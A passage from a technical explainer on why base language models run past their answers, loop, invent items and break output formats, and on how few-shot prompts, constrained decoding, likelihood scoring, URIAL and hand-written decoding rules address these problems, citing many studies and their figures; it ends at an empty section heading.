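Software should record which outputs reached the length cap, because they may be incomplete. *Beyond Token Alignment*, a 2026 paper on training one model with the help of another, treats a response that reaches the maximum length without an end token as truncated and adds no end token. Adding one would train the model to stop in mid-sentence.

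### When the model and the server expect different end tokens

Many models have more than one token that can end an output. Base models typically use one that marks the end of a document, while tuned models often use another that marks the end of a conversational turn. A configuration file lists the tokens that should make the server stop generating. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, compared these files across several model families. The files for the base versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 list only an end-of-document token, while those for the tuned versions also list one or more tokens for conversations.

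If a server runs a tuned Qwen3 model with the base model's list of stop tokens, the server won't stop at the end-of-turn token, and the model may go on to write the user's next message. Correcting the list fixes this, but it doesn't help with a base model that never generates the token on the list. Qwen3-1.7B-Base gave the end-of-turn token a probability of about $10^{-11}$ at the points where its outputs ended. At that rate, the token would appear on average once every 100 billion tokens.

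Two models with the same list of stop tokens can still stop differently. The base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 list the same two tokens, but the base model tends to end with the end-of-document token and the tuned model with the end-of-turn token. Token names can also be misleading. According to *Beyond Token Alignment*, Kimi-K2.7-Code ends its responses with an end-of-turn token, even though its tokenizer also defines a token named "EOS", for end of sequence.

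Yang and colleagues began studying this problem because their models no longer stopped generating text. They were training base models by on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model generates solutions and a tuned "teacher" model scores every token. The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's, and training makes tokens with negative scores less likely.

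Suppose, using invented numbers, that the student ends a solution with the end-of-document token, to which it gives a probability of 0.8. The teacher also predicts that the text will end, but gives that token 0.01 and the end-of-turn token 0.95. The student's token then scores ln(0.01/0.8), or −4.4, so the student is penalized for stopping in the right place. Measurements of Qwen3-1.7B-Base showed an equally severe effect. The probability it gave its own end token fell from about 0.8 to almost zero during training, and many of its solutions reached the limit of 7,168 tokens, often with the correct answer near the beginning.

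Adding the end-of-turn token to the server's list made almost no difference, because the student never generated it. Adding up the probabilities of all the end tokens before computing the score greatly shortened the outputs of Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 students. In the example, the teacher's total is 0.96 and the score becomes ln(0.96/0.8), or +0.18.

The initial 0.8 also shows that some base models end their answers on their own. However, the prompts were maths problems, for which Qwen3's base models already resemble tuned ones. The figure also comes from the last position of each output, where a high chance of ending is expected. It is therefore weak evidence of how a base model answers other kinds of question. Another model, K2-Horizon-7B, developed much of its preference for the end-of-turn token in midtraining, before instruction tuning began.

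### Repetition and invention

A model that continues past the answer has to generate something, even if it has nothing relevant left to add. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) examined what models generate once their knowledge runs out. They tested Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with prompts such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by the number 1 to start the list. The rings have only five colors, so a model that lists 25 has to repeat itself or make things up.

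Within a single list, the models usually gave correct items first, then invented ones, and finally repeated earlier items. Small models began repeating themselves sooner, and larger ones invented more. For questions about people who don't exist, invented items made up about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones.

Instruction tuning had an effect similar to that of model size. Tuned models were more likely than their base versions to generate an end-of-sequence token early, but on average they also repeated themselves less and invented more facts. The tuned Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters was an exception because it often stopped or changed the subject. Nearly all the tuned models invented more when asked to list only facts they were sure of.

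This matters for a question-answering system because a few lines of code can detect a repeated phrase, while an invented item looks just like a correct one. Sampling with more randomness also made Pythia-12B repeat itself less, but invent more items and recall fewer correct ones.

The prompt may explain part of the shift after tuning. The text promises 25 items, and a model trained to follow instructions may supply 25 for that reason. When the researchers removed the number from the prompt, larger Pythia models still invented more items than small ones, averaging 6.2 per list compared with 2.9. Because this test compared model sizes, it doesn't show how much of the difference between base and tuned models came from following the prompt.

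*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found a similar pattern in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. It sorted the models' failed attempts at problems beyond their ability. As the problems became harder, the share of these attempts stuck in repetition fell from 13% to 2%. Plausible but faulty reasoning made up 57% to 68% of the failures at every level of difficulty. Most of the rest, 30% to 40% of all failures, kept proposing new approaches without end.

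### Tuned models that fail to stop

Tuned models rarely run on after an answer like "Canberra". They mostly fail to stop on long calculations, problems that are too hard for them, or very strange prompts. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 tasks intended to cause loops, including long division and logical paradoxes. The three base models they tested got stuck in 16% to 22% of the tasks and the five instruction-tuned models in 18% to 25%, so tuning did not reduce looping on these tasks. Open reasoning models got stuck in 15% to 62%. Nearly all the loops in base and instruction-tuned models were repeated digits, while reasoning models also repeated whole statements. On ordinary exam questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark, every base and instruction-tuned model looped in at most 1.5% of cases.

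In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on problems from a school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it had learned from, looped in 4%.

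They attribute part of this difference to what a small model fails to learn. Suppose the larger model moves a solution forward 70% of the time and restates an earlier point 30% of the time. The right way forward depends on the problem, and the small model can't tell which of five possible steps is right. It spreads the 70% over them, at 14% each, while restating keeps its 30%. Restating is then the most likely option, so under greedy decoding the small model restates every time. Sampling with more randomness nearly eliminated the loops, but the small model's responses were still much longer than the larger model's.

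Developers meet the problem in routine evaluations. The software company JetBrains reports in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) that the reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B sometimes never finished reasoning. Without a limit, they would fill the context window and score close to zero, so JetBrains forced every reasoning model to move on to its answer after 32,000 tokens. Such a limit doesn't guarantee an answer. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) describes models that keep reasoning in the part of the output reserved for the answer, sometimes in a loop of "Wait, let me continue". Most of these outputs count as wrong because they reach the length limit without a final answer in the required form.

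Larger commercial models can fail in the same way, though the best evidence comes from very unusual prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often responses would reach 20,000 tokens when prompts were generated from strings of about 40 tokens that need not form sentences. With one common source of prompts, the estimated rate was 7.2% for Qwen3.8-27B, 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Phi-4-reasoning reached the limit on all 200 prompts. The researchers warn that these are not estimates of how often the models fail in normal use. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the limit, hidden reasoning had used up all the tokens, leaving no visible text.

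## Why a base model's answers break the format that software expects

A base model can answer a question, stop in the right place and still produce text that the next program can't read. If the travel site's database requires `{"year": 1932}`, the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932." causes an error, although a person would accept it.

### What a parser accepts

A parser is code that reads the model's output using fixed rules. For a multiple-choice question, it looks for an option letter. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), which tests whether misleading hints sway a model, counts a response as invalid (an out-of-option answer) if it contains no letter, several conflicting letters without a final choice, a refusal, or a letter that isn't on the list.

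A list parser splits the text at numbers or bullets, so it works only if the model marks every item in the same way. JSON is stricter, because a missing closing brace or a polite sentence before the object makes the whole object unreadable. Developers can repair some of these errors. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) used a software library to fix missing or extra braces in its tuned models' output, but it didn't test JSON output from its base models.

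A more lenient parser rejects fewer outputs but stores more wrong answers, as when the rule in the bridge example picked up the worksheet's revision date.

### A format instruction is more text to continue

A base model treats "Answer with a single letter" as text to continue. The line makes some continuations likelier, but pretraining does not single it out as something to obey. On an exam sheet, such a line usually comes before a set of questions, and the pupils' answers are on another page. "Return a JSON object with the field year" could come from a programming tutorial, where a description of a second field might come next. Instruction tuning changes this by training the model on many requests for a format, each paired with a response in that format.

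Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave social science surveys to base and tuned versions of five models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families, plus one model with no published base version. Each prompt described a person or a situation, asked for a rating on a numbered scale, such as how fair someone's wage was, and told the model to respond with only the number. The base models gave significantly more invalid responses. Many of these responses could not be read as a rating without guesswork, and the base models also tended to list several options. The tuned models' few invalid responses included refusals to make a hiring decision.

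Base models don't always break the format. In *DeCAP* (2025), Bae, Choi and Lee tested eight somewhat older models on multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. They prompted the models to answer with "a single alphabet A, B, or C", listed the three options and ended the prompt with "Answer:". On 3,600 questions, the base version of Llama 2 7B gave 14 answers that weren't among the options, Llama 2 13B gave one, and Llama 3 8B gave none.

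Ending the prompt with "Answer:" probably helped a lot to make the output readable, as a similar ending did in QSTN's survey example. The scoring was also lenient, since an output counted if it included an option letter, and generation stopped after 16 tokens. Readable answers could still be wrong. Llama 2 7B chose the right option in only 39% of cases, when guessing among three would give 33%.

### From a question to a correct entry in the database

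An output has to get through several stages before it is any use, and each stage loses some. The share of questions that end in a correct, readable answer is the yield:

$$\text{yield} = P(A)\; P(E \mid A)\; P(R \mid A, E)\; P(C \mid A, E, R)$$

$A$ means that the model attempts an answer, $E$ means that the output ends or that the software can cut it in the right place, $R$ means that the parser can read the output, and $C$ means that the answer is correct and meets every stated condition.

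Suppose that the four rates are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. The yield is their product, about 0.52. Out of 100 questions, the model never attempts 10, runs on in a way that can't be repaired in 18, produces something unreadable in 7, and gives a readable but wrong answer in 13. Nearly three quarters of the failures have nothing to do with what the model knows, though a developer who sees a score of 52% might conclude that it doesn't know the subject.

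The vertical bars in the formula mean that the last rate, 0.8, applies only to outputs that passed the first three stages. Those outputs may come from the easier questions. Perfecting the first three stages would therefore raise the yield to 0.8 only if the additional answers that got through were correct as often as the rest.

### Unreadable answers to a bar exam

Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) measured two of these rates on legal questions in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*. They gave Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B 200 multiple-choice questions from a practice American bar exam, before and after fine-tuning the models on other bar questions. Each response had to contain the area of law, an explanation and one letter from A to D. The researchers tried three layouts (JSON, Markdown headings and a numbered list), put the letter before or after the explanation, and gave either one worked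 example or none.

The models tested "before fine-tuning" were not necessarily base models. Llama 3 was very probably the instruction-tuned release, because the paper credits its head start to instruction tuning and lists its stop token as the one that ends a conversational turn. The paper doesn't say which release of Llama 2 it used. The study is therefore better evidence of the problems that unreadable output causes than of how base and tuned models differ.

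The table gives averages over all prompt layouts. An output without a readable letter counted as wrong. The "accuracy if readable" columns are not in the paper; they show accuracy divided by the share of readable outputs.

| Training questions per area of law | Llama 2: unreadable | Llama 2: accuracy | Llama 2: accuracy if readable | Llama 3: unreadable | Llama 3: accuracy | Llama 3: accuracy if readable |
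|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 18.5% | 32% | 30.5% | 35.8% | 51% |
| 1 | 31.0% | 21.9% | 32% | 12.5% | 46.1% | 53% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 31.7% | 33% | 1.6% | 51.6% | 52% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 34.1% | 35% | 1.6% | 52.5% | 53% |
| Up to 225 | 5.0% | 36.8% | 39% | 0.7% | 51.6% | 52% |

Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the models got better at both answering the test and following the prompt. Llama 3's accuracy rose by 17 points after training on 20 questions per area, but its accuracy on readable outputs hardly changed, which suggests that it did not get better at answering the test. Llama 2's accuracy on readable outputs did improve, by about 6 points with the full training set, though most of its overall gain also came from producing more readable outputs. The readable outputs before and after training cover different sets of questions, so small differences in accuracy on them mean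 little.

The rate of unreadable output varied widely with the prompt layout. Llama 3's median rate before fine-tuning was only 6%, but its worst layout made every output unreadable. Including a worked example in the prompt greatly reduced failures for both models. Without one, JSON produced fewer failures than Markdown or the numbered list.

Llama 2 sometimes answered the question and then invented new questions with options and answers. These did little harm because they nearly always opened with the same label, so the parser could cut them off. Llama 3 often began by repeating the prompt's description of the layout. This did much more harm because the repeated text contained the headings that the parser searched for.

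Both models also got stuck repeating a sentence until they reached the token limit. The parser could still find the answer letter if it came before the explanation, but if the explanation came first, the letter never appeared. Putting the answer first therefore preserves it when the output doesn't stop, but makes the model choose a letter before writing any reasoning.

### Lists from newer base models

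*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of three models much newer than Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024). Its benchmark has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten facts. Some questions require a flat list, such as the songs nominated for an award, and others require a list with details under each item, such as the recipient and the result.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave the base models five worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models none, because a base model without examples might fail to produce a list at all, and its score would then be a poor measure of its knowledge. The factual score in the table is an F1 score, which is high only if the response lists most of the correct items and few incorrect ones. The other columns give percentages of responses.

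| Model | Factual score | No format error | Mixed list types | Too few items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 9.1 | 43.6 | 15.6 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, tuned | 16.0 | 53.9 | 0.7 | 29.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, base | 4.9 | 37.7 | 34.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, tuned | 8.3 | 55.4 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, base | 8.6 | 42.5 | 18.6 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, tuned | 13.4 | 49.8 | 3.5 | 20.2 |

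Tuning raised the factual score by more than half in all three pairs, but the gap in format was smaller. On the benchmark's overall format score, which appears to give mixed lists some credit, the base version of Qwen 3.5 9B scored 55.9 and the tuned version 62.0. The base version of the 35B model scored slightly higher than the tuned one, at 52.0 against 51.7. Given five examples, these base models could manage most of the list format that their tuned versions could. Nobody ran the base models without examples, so it isn't clear how much the examples taught them and how much they could already do.

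The remaining errors differed between base and tuned models. Base models often mixed the two kinds of list, giving details under some items but not others. Tuned models mostly avoided this but were more likely to stop before the minimum of three items. Both chose the wrong kind of list in 14% to 26% of responses. When the tuned models reasoned before answering, their format scores rose to between 75 and 90.

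The factual score depends on format as well as knowledge. The parser has to find the items before a second model can judge them, so a muddled list can lose credit for facts that the base model got right. The base models also received their examples in a minimal chat template, and an unfamiliar template can badly hurt a base model's performance, as it did with Qwen2.5-Math. Some of the gap in factual scores may therefore come from the format or the prompt.

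### Constrained decoding

Software can also make broken output impossible. Constrained decoding forbids every token that would break a given grammar or schema, without any change to the model's weights. A schema is a formal description of the fields an object must have and the values they may take. According to *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), JSON Schema has become a key language for writing these constraints, and OpenAI and other providers support it directly. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the general procedure, which repeats for each token:

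1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, as usual.
2. A checking program takes the text so far and tests which tokens could come next without breaking the constraints.
3. The software sets the probability of all the other tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one.
4. The decoding rule picks a token from what remains.

Written out, the new probability of a token is

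$$p_C(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{Z_t} & \text{if } x_t \text{ is allowed} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model gave to all the allowed tokens. If $Z_t$ is close to one, the constraint changes almost nothing. If it is tiny, the model was about to write something else.

Suppose the schema for the bridge question allows an object with one field, `year`, which holds a four-digit year or the word "unknown". The base model is about to continue the worksheet and gives an opening brace a probability of 0.1%. Since the output must begin with a brace, the software raises this to 100%. The schema also sets the field's name, so the value is the first part the model determines. The table uses invented numbers and treats each value as one token.

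| What comes after `{"year":` | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| A blank for the pupil to fill in | 94.5% | Forbidden |
| 1998 | 3.0% | 55% |
| 1932 | 2.0% | 36% |
| "unknown" | 0.5% | 9% |

Every output is now valid unless the length cap cuts it off. The chance of the correct year at this step rises from 2% to 36%, but the chance of a wrong value also rises, from 3.5% to 64%. The object `{"year": 1998}` satisfies the schema, as does `{"year": 1932}`. The parser would previously have rejected most of the failures, but now they go into the database.

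### What constraints do to accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding makes answers worse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions it can't. For a correct answer $y^*$ that the constraint allows,

$$P_C(y^*) = \frac{P_\theta(y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \;\ge\; P_\theta(y^*)$$

because every $Z_t$ is at most one. Masking only takes probability away from invalid outputs and shares it among the valid ones. The proof compares the same prompt, the same required format and the same reasoning before the answer. It also treats a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. A strict parser does the same, but a human reader doesn't.

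In experiments with models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, constrained decoding matched or beat free generation whenever the prompt and format were the same. The most reliable gains, of up to 17.4%, came from constraints that also ruled out impossible answers. For example, when the task was to join the last letters of four names, requiring exactly four letters turned some wrong answers into correct ones.

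Other measurements show losses, including those in *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), which tested six tuned open-weight models on maths, science and logic problems. Asking for a structured format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it with a grammar lowered accuracy by another 1.6. These losses are consistent with the proof for two reasons. Lee and colleagues looked for the answer by other means when an output didn't parse, so a malformed but correct answer could still count. The models also had to reason inside the required structure, so the grammar could change their reasoning.

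*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found nearly the opposite split between the effects of requesting JSON and enforcing it with a grammar. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while the grammar lowered it by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Because the effects vary so much between checkpoints, an average is of little use to developers, who have to test their intended checkpoint with and without the grammar.

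A strict schema can make very small models much less accurate. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports that, in tests of models with under 2 billion parameters, the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the accuracy of the answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The loss nearly disappears if only valid outputs count, because the share that was both valid and correct fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. The share that was valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

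Ray also had a small tuned Qwen model turn meeting requests into calendar entries. When the prompt alone asked for JSON, all the outputs were valid and 91.5% were correct. With the schema enforced, all were still valid but only 48.0% were correct. Nearly every error was a wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Since the outputs were already valid without enforcement, a mask that removes only invalid outputs should have changed nothing. Perhaps the grammar was stricter than the validity check, for example by fixing the order of the fields or the spacing.

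These measurements come mostly from tuned models, and base models may well do worse. Lee and colleagues left out the setting where a grammar enforces the format but the prompt doesn't mention it, because it made even tuned models incoherent. A base model is in a similar position if it treats the format instruction as just another line of a worksheet. The grammar forces it to produce an object to which it gave almost no probability, and what it puts in the fields may have little to do with the question.

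Training can improve the values as well as the structure. *STAGE* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to turn source texts into JSON. Before this training, using a grammar made more outputs fit the schema but didn't make the values more accurate. The training raised the accuracy of the values by 22 points and the share of exactly correct objects by 36 points. Using the grammar after training made the results slightly worse.

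### Comparing the options without generating text

If the possible answers are known in advance, the model doesn't have to write anything. The software appends each option to the prompt in turn, reads off the probability that the model gives to it, and picks the highest. For an option $o$ made of tokens $o_1, \dots, o_n$ after a prompt $c$, the score is

$$\log p_\theta(o \mid c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(o_i \mid c, o_{<i})$$

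Likelihood scoring, in which software compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option, suits base models because it needs only next-token prediction. The output can't run on or fall outside the options. However, each extra token lowers an option's sum of log-probabilities, so long options are at a disadvantage unless the software compares only the option letters or corrects for length. The method also can't answer an open question, such as what caused a delay in construction.

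Software can avoid format errors by comparing only the probabilities of the answer letters, but this can hide how unlikely the model was to give an answer. Suppose a base model is about to write another exam question and gives the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.8%, 0.6%, 0.4% and 0.2%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they become 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The result looks like a mild preference for A, even though the model had a 98% chance of writing something other than these four letters.

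*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case of this in tuned models. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with a letter, and then asked how many out of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 100% because it was about to answer the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion, but the software rescaled their probabilities and returned a forecast anyway.

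Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at predicting whether a reader succeeded, scoring 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the score rose to 0.62 with the same options and rescaling.

One recommended check is how much total probability the options had before rescaling. A low total is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the scores are useless. In one test, the software compared the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" to estimate whether a model's own answer was correct. The two words together typically had a probability below one in ten million, yet the comparison scored 0.66 on exam questions and 0.86 on trivia. A developer can only find out whether the scores are any good by testing them on questions with known answers.

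## How examples, decoding rules and instruction tuning supply the missing behaviour

Likelihood scoring can't answer open-ended questions. The model has to write those answers itself, and a base model needs help to do that. Developers can change the prompt, the decoding rule or the weights. It makes sense to try them in that order, because a prompt takes minutes to change and training takes far longer.

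### A few-shot prompt for the bridge question

This is a complete prompt that asks a base model when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened:

```
Each entry has a passage, a question and an answer. The answer is a
four-digit year, or "unknown" if the passage does not give one.

Passage: The Forth Bridge carries trains between Edinburgh and Fife.
It opened in March 1890 after eight years of work.
Question: When did the Forth Bridge open?
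Answer: 1890

Passage: Tower Bridge crosses the Thames next to the Tower of London.
Its two towers are 65 metres high.
Question: When did Tower Bridge open?
Answer: unknown

Passage: Work on the Golden Gate Bridge began in 1933. The bridge
opened in May 1937.
Question: When did the Golden Gate Bridge open?
Answer: 1937

Passage: The Sydney Harbour Bridge links the city centre with the
North Shore. Work began in 1923, and the bridge opened in March 1932.
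Question: When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?
Answer:
```

Three answered questions in a row make it very unlikely that the text is a quiz sheet. With the earlier invented figures for the "Q:" and "A:" layout, the probability of a quiz sheet falls from 14% to less than 1%, and the probability that the fourth question gets an answer rises from 88% to 97%.

The examples also set the length and format of the answer, which is either a year alone or one lower-case word. The Golden Gate passage contains two years, and its answer shows which one to give. The Tower Bridge entry shows when to abstain. The instruction at the top also covers when to abstain, but a base model may treat it as just another line of text.

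The model still writes past the answer, but the examples make that text predictable: a line break, an empty line and another "Passage:". The software can therefore cut the output at the first line break.

The examples take up space in the context window because every request has to include them. A server can process the fixed part of the prompt once and cache the result, which saves most of the computing time. Upkeep is harder to avoid, because someone has to write a new example whenever the rules change, such as when the site decides that a rebuilt bridge should be dated from its reopening. A new checkpoint may also need a different prompt altogether. Qwen2.5-Math, for instance, did better with no examples than with four.

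Pairing example questions with the wrong answers can make a base model perform worse than giving it no examples. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench, a set of chat tasks that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The model scored 6.25 with no examples and 7.81 with six worked examples. When they shifted the answers by one, so that each question had its neighbour's answer, the score fell to 2.13. A developer could introduce the same error by sorting one column of a spreadsheet without the other.

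### Prompts that end partway through a token

The bridge prompt ends with a colon and no space. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, usually attach a space to the word after it, so the model's training text mostly had "Answer:" followed by a single token containing both the space and "unknown". If the prompt already ends with a space, that token no longer fits. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, call this the partial-token problem, where the prompt stops partway through the token that would normally come next.

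A clear example is the prompt "natural language processin". The only sensible continuation is "g", yet a small Llama 3.2 model gave it a probability of 0.002. The tokenizer always turns "processing" into one token, so whenever the separate pieces "process" and "in" appeared together in training, something other than "g" followed.

A trailing space could do particular harm in the bridge prompt if the tokenizer joins spaces to words but not to digits, as some do. The space would then make "unknown" much less likely without making the years less likely, so the system would abstain less often, and the cause would be hard to spot.

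In English, it is enough to end the prompt with a complete word and no space after it. This doesn't work in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of Chinese word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. German compounds and computer code have the same problem. In code, with most tokenizers, over half of the boundaries that follow punctuation marks fall inside a longer token.

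To measure the effect of ending a prompt inside a token, researchers asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the first part of the repetition. Accuracy was 60% to 95% lower when this part ended inside a token than when it ended at the previous token boundary. Larger models did no better. Token healing, a common fix, removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model start with the removed text, but its results were mixed. A more thorough method, which considers every token sequence that could cover the prompt, brought accuracy on this task to 100%.

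### How far prompting went on medical exams

In *OpenMedLM*, Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues (2024) built up a prompt in stages for Yi-34B, an open foundation model without medical fine-tuning. They compared Yi-34B with Meditron-70B, which is twice the size and fine-tuned for medicine. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

| Prompt | MedQA (US licensing exam) | PubMedQA (research abstracts) | MMLU, medical subjects |
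|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 58.4 | 53.4 | 72.6 |
| Fixed examples, chosen at random | 61.5 | 57.0 | 77.3 |
| Examples with written-out reasoning | 66.6 | 68.2 | 75.2 |
| The five most similar training questions, with reasoning | 69.5 | 72.4 | 78.7 |
| The same, with a vote over several runs | 72.6 | 77.3 | 81.6 |
| Meditron-70B, its best result | 70.2 | 81.6 | 77.6 |

Plain examples account for 3.1 of the 14.2 points gained on MedQA. Most of the gain came from making the model reason before it answers and from taking a vote across several runs with the options shuffled. These steps do more than repair the output, but they also take more computation. Software has to search a store of training questions for every request, so it can't cache one fixed prompt, and the repeated runs multiply the amount of text the model generates.

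The comparison somewhat favours Yi-34B, because Meditron's scores came from its own developers, who had used voting but only random examples. Without examples or reasoning, Meditron scored 65.4% on MedQA and Yi-34B scored 58.4%. Both models are now old, and the size of the gain from prompting alone is the result that matters to a developer.

### URIAL, one prompt for every request

The bridge prompt and the medical prompts each serve one task. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) wanted a single prompt that would let a base model respond to anything. They began by measuring what tuning changes.

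"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" compares the base model Llama-2-7B with its tuned version, Llama-2-7B-chat. The tuned model responded to 1,000 requests using greedy decoding. At each position in a response, the base model was given the request and the response so far, and the tuned model's next token was ranked among the base model's predictions. That token ranked first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. Tokens outside the top three were mostly ones of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". Words that carried the facts were usually the base model's first choice. The two models differed most at the start of a response.

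These figures make the base model look more capable than it is on its own, because it always continued from the tuned model's text. In a 200-token response, 22.3% means that the two models' first choices differ on about 45 tokens. Even one of these differences can prevent an answer. If the base model starts with "How", for example, it will probably write another question.

URIAL is a 1,011-token prompt meant to get the base model past that point. It describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three requests with answers. The requests are about renewable energy, questioning a suspect, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The answer to the last is a polite refusal. The answers have a friendly opening, and the longer ones continue with a numbered list.

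OpenAI's models graded the results from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, factuality, tone and other qualities. The base version of Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a simple template and 4.33 with URIAL, while its chat version averaged 4.47. With URIAL, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B scored higher than their tuned versions (4.63 to 4.44 and 4.74 to 4.67). Some of that lead may reflect the grading, since an engaging tone raised the score and the examples used that tone heavily.

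The lead mostly disappeared on a different test. Zhao and colleagues ran URIAL on MT-Bench, where each task has a follow-up request.

| Model | URIAL, first request | Tuned, first request | URIAL, follow-up | Tuned, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

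URIAL won only on first requests, and only with Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It scored poorly on follow-up requests because none of its examples contains one. Adding a follow-up to each example raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 5.31 to 6.44. Using more good-quality examples also helped, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30.

### What the decoding rule contributes

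Some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. With those settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first requests of MT-Bench, compared to 7.00 with URIAL. When Zhao and colleagues made the sampling more random, the base model's score fell sharply, while the tuned version did about equally well with every setting. Anyone comparing prompts for a base model therefore has to keep the decoding settings fixed.

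A repetition penalty suits essay writing better than extracting answers from a passage. In the bridge prompt, the model has to copy the year from the passage, but some serving software also penalizes tokens that appear in the prompt. This would make the model less likely to generate the correct year.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, went further and wrote a complete decoding rule by hand. At each step it adds a score $r$ to every token in the vocabulary, which changes the base model's probabilities as follows:

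$$p_{\text{new}}(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; e^{\,r(w,x)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $w$ is a candidate token, $x$ is the text so far, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A score of +1 multiplies a token's weight by 2.7, and a score of −5 divides it by 148. The score comes from three rules:

1. **End sooner.** The end-of-sequence token gets a score of 15 × length ÷ 250, where length is the number of tokens in the response so far. After 100 tokens the score is +6, which would raise a 1% chance of stopping to about 80%.
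2. **Change 15 fixed tokens.** "I" gets −5 and "should" −6, because the base model often began a wrongful refusal with such words. Angle brackets get −4, so that the model doesn't repeat the template's markers. Line breaks, list marks and the exclamation mark get +1.
3. **Don't repeat.** Every token that has already appeared gets −1.5. The published code also applies this to the words of the request, which should discourage the model from writing the question out again.

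None of the rules depends on the meaning of the request. Hewitt and colleagues compared the base version of Llama-2-7B, with and without the rules, against the same model after instruction tuning. A judge model picked the better of two responses, with a correction for length, so equal models would each win 50% of the time. The base model won 2.4% of comparisons without the rules and 24.4% with all three. Removing only the first rule lowered the win rate to 10.4%, removing only the second lowered it to 16.3%, and removing only the third lowered it to 14.3%.

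The researchers compared the adapted model with a Llama-2-7B that they had tuned themselves on about 1,000 examples, a much weaker model than Meta's own chat release. The adapted model still lost three out of four comparisons. They considered only one of the paper's three sample responses, about the rules of kickball, a really good answer. The decoding rules also suit long responses better than short ones. After a two-token answer such as a year, the first rule multiplies the weight of the end-of-sequence token by only 1.13, so a system that needs short answers still needs a stop string.

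### Training on answers without questions

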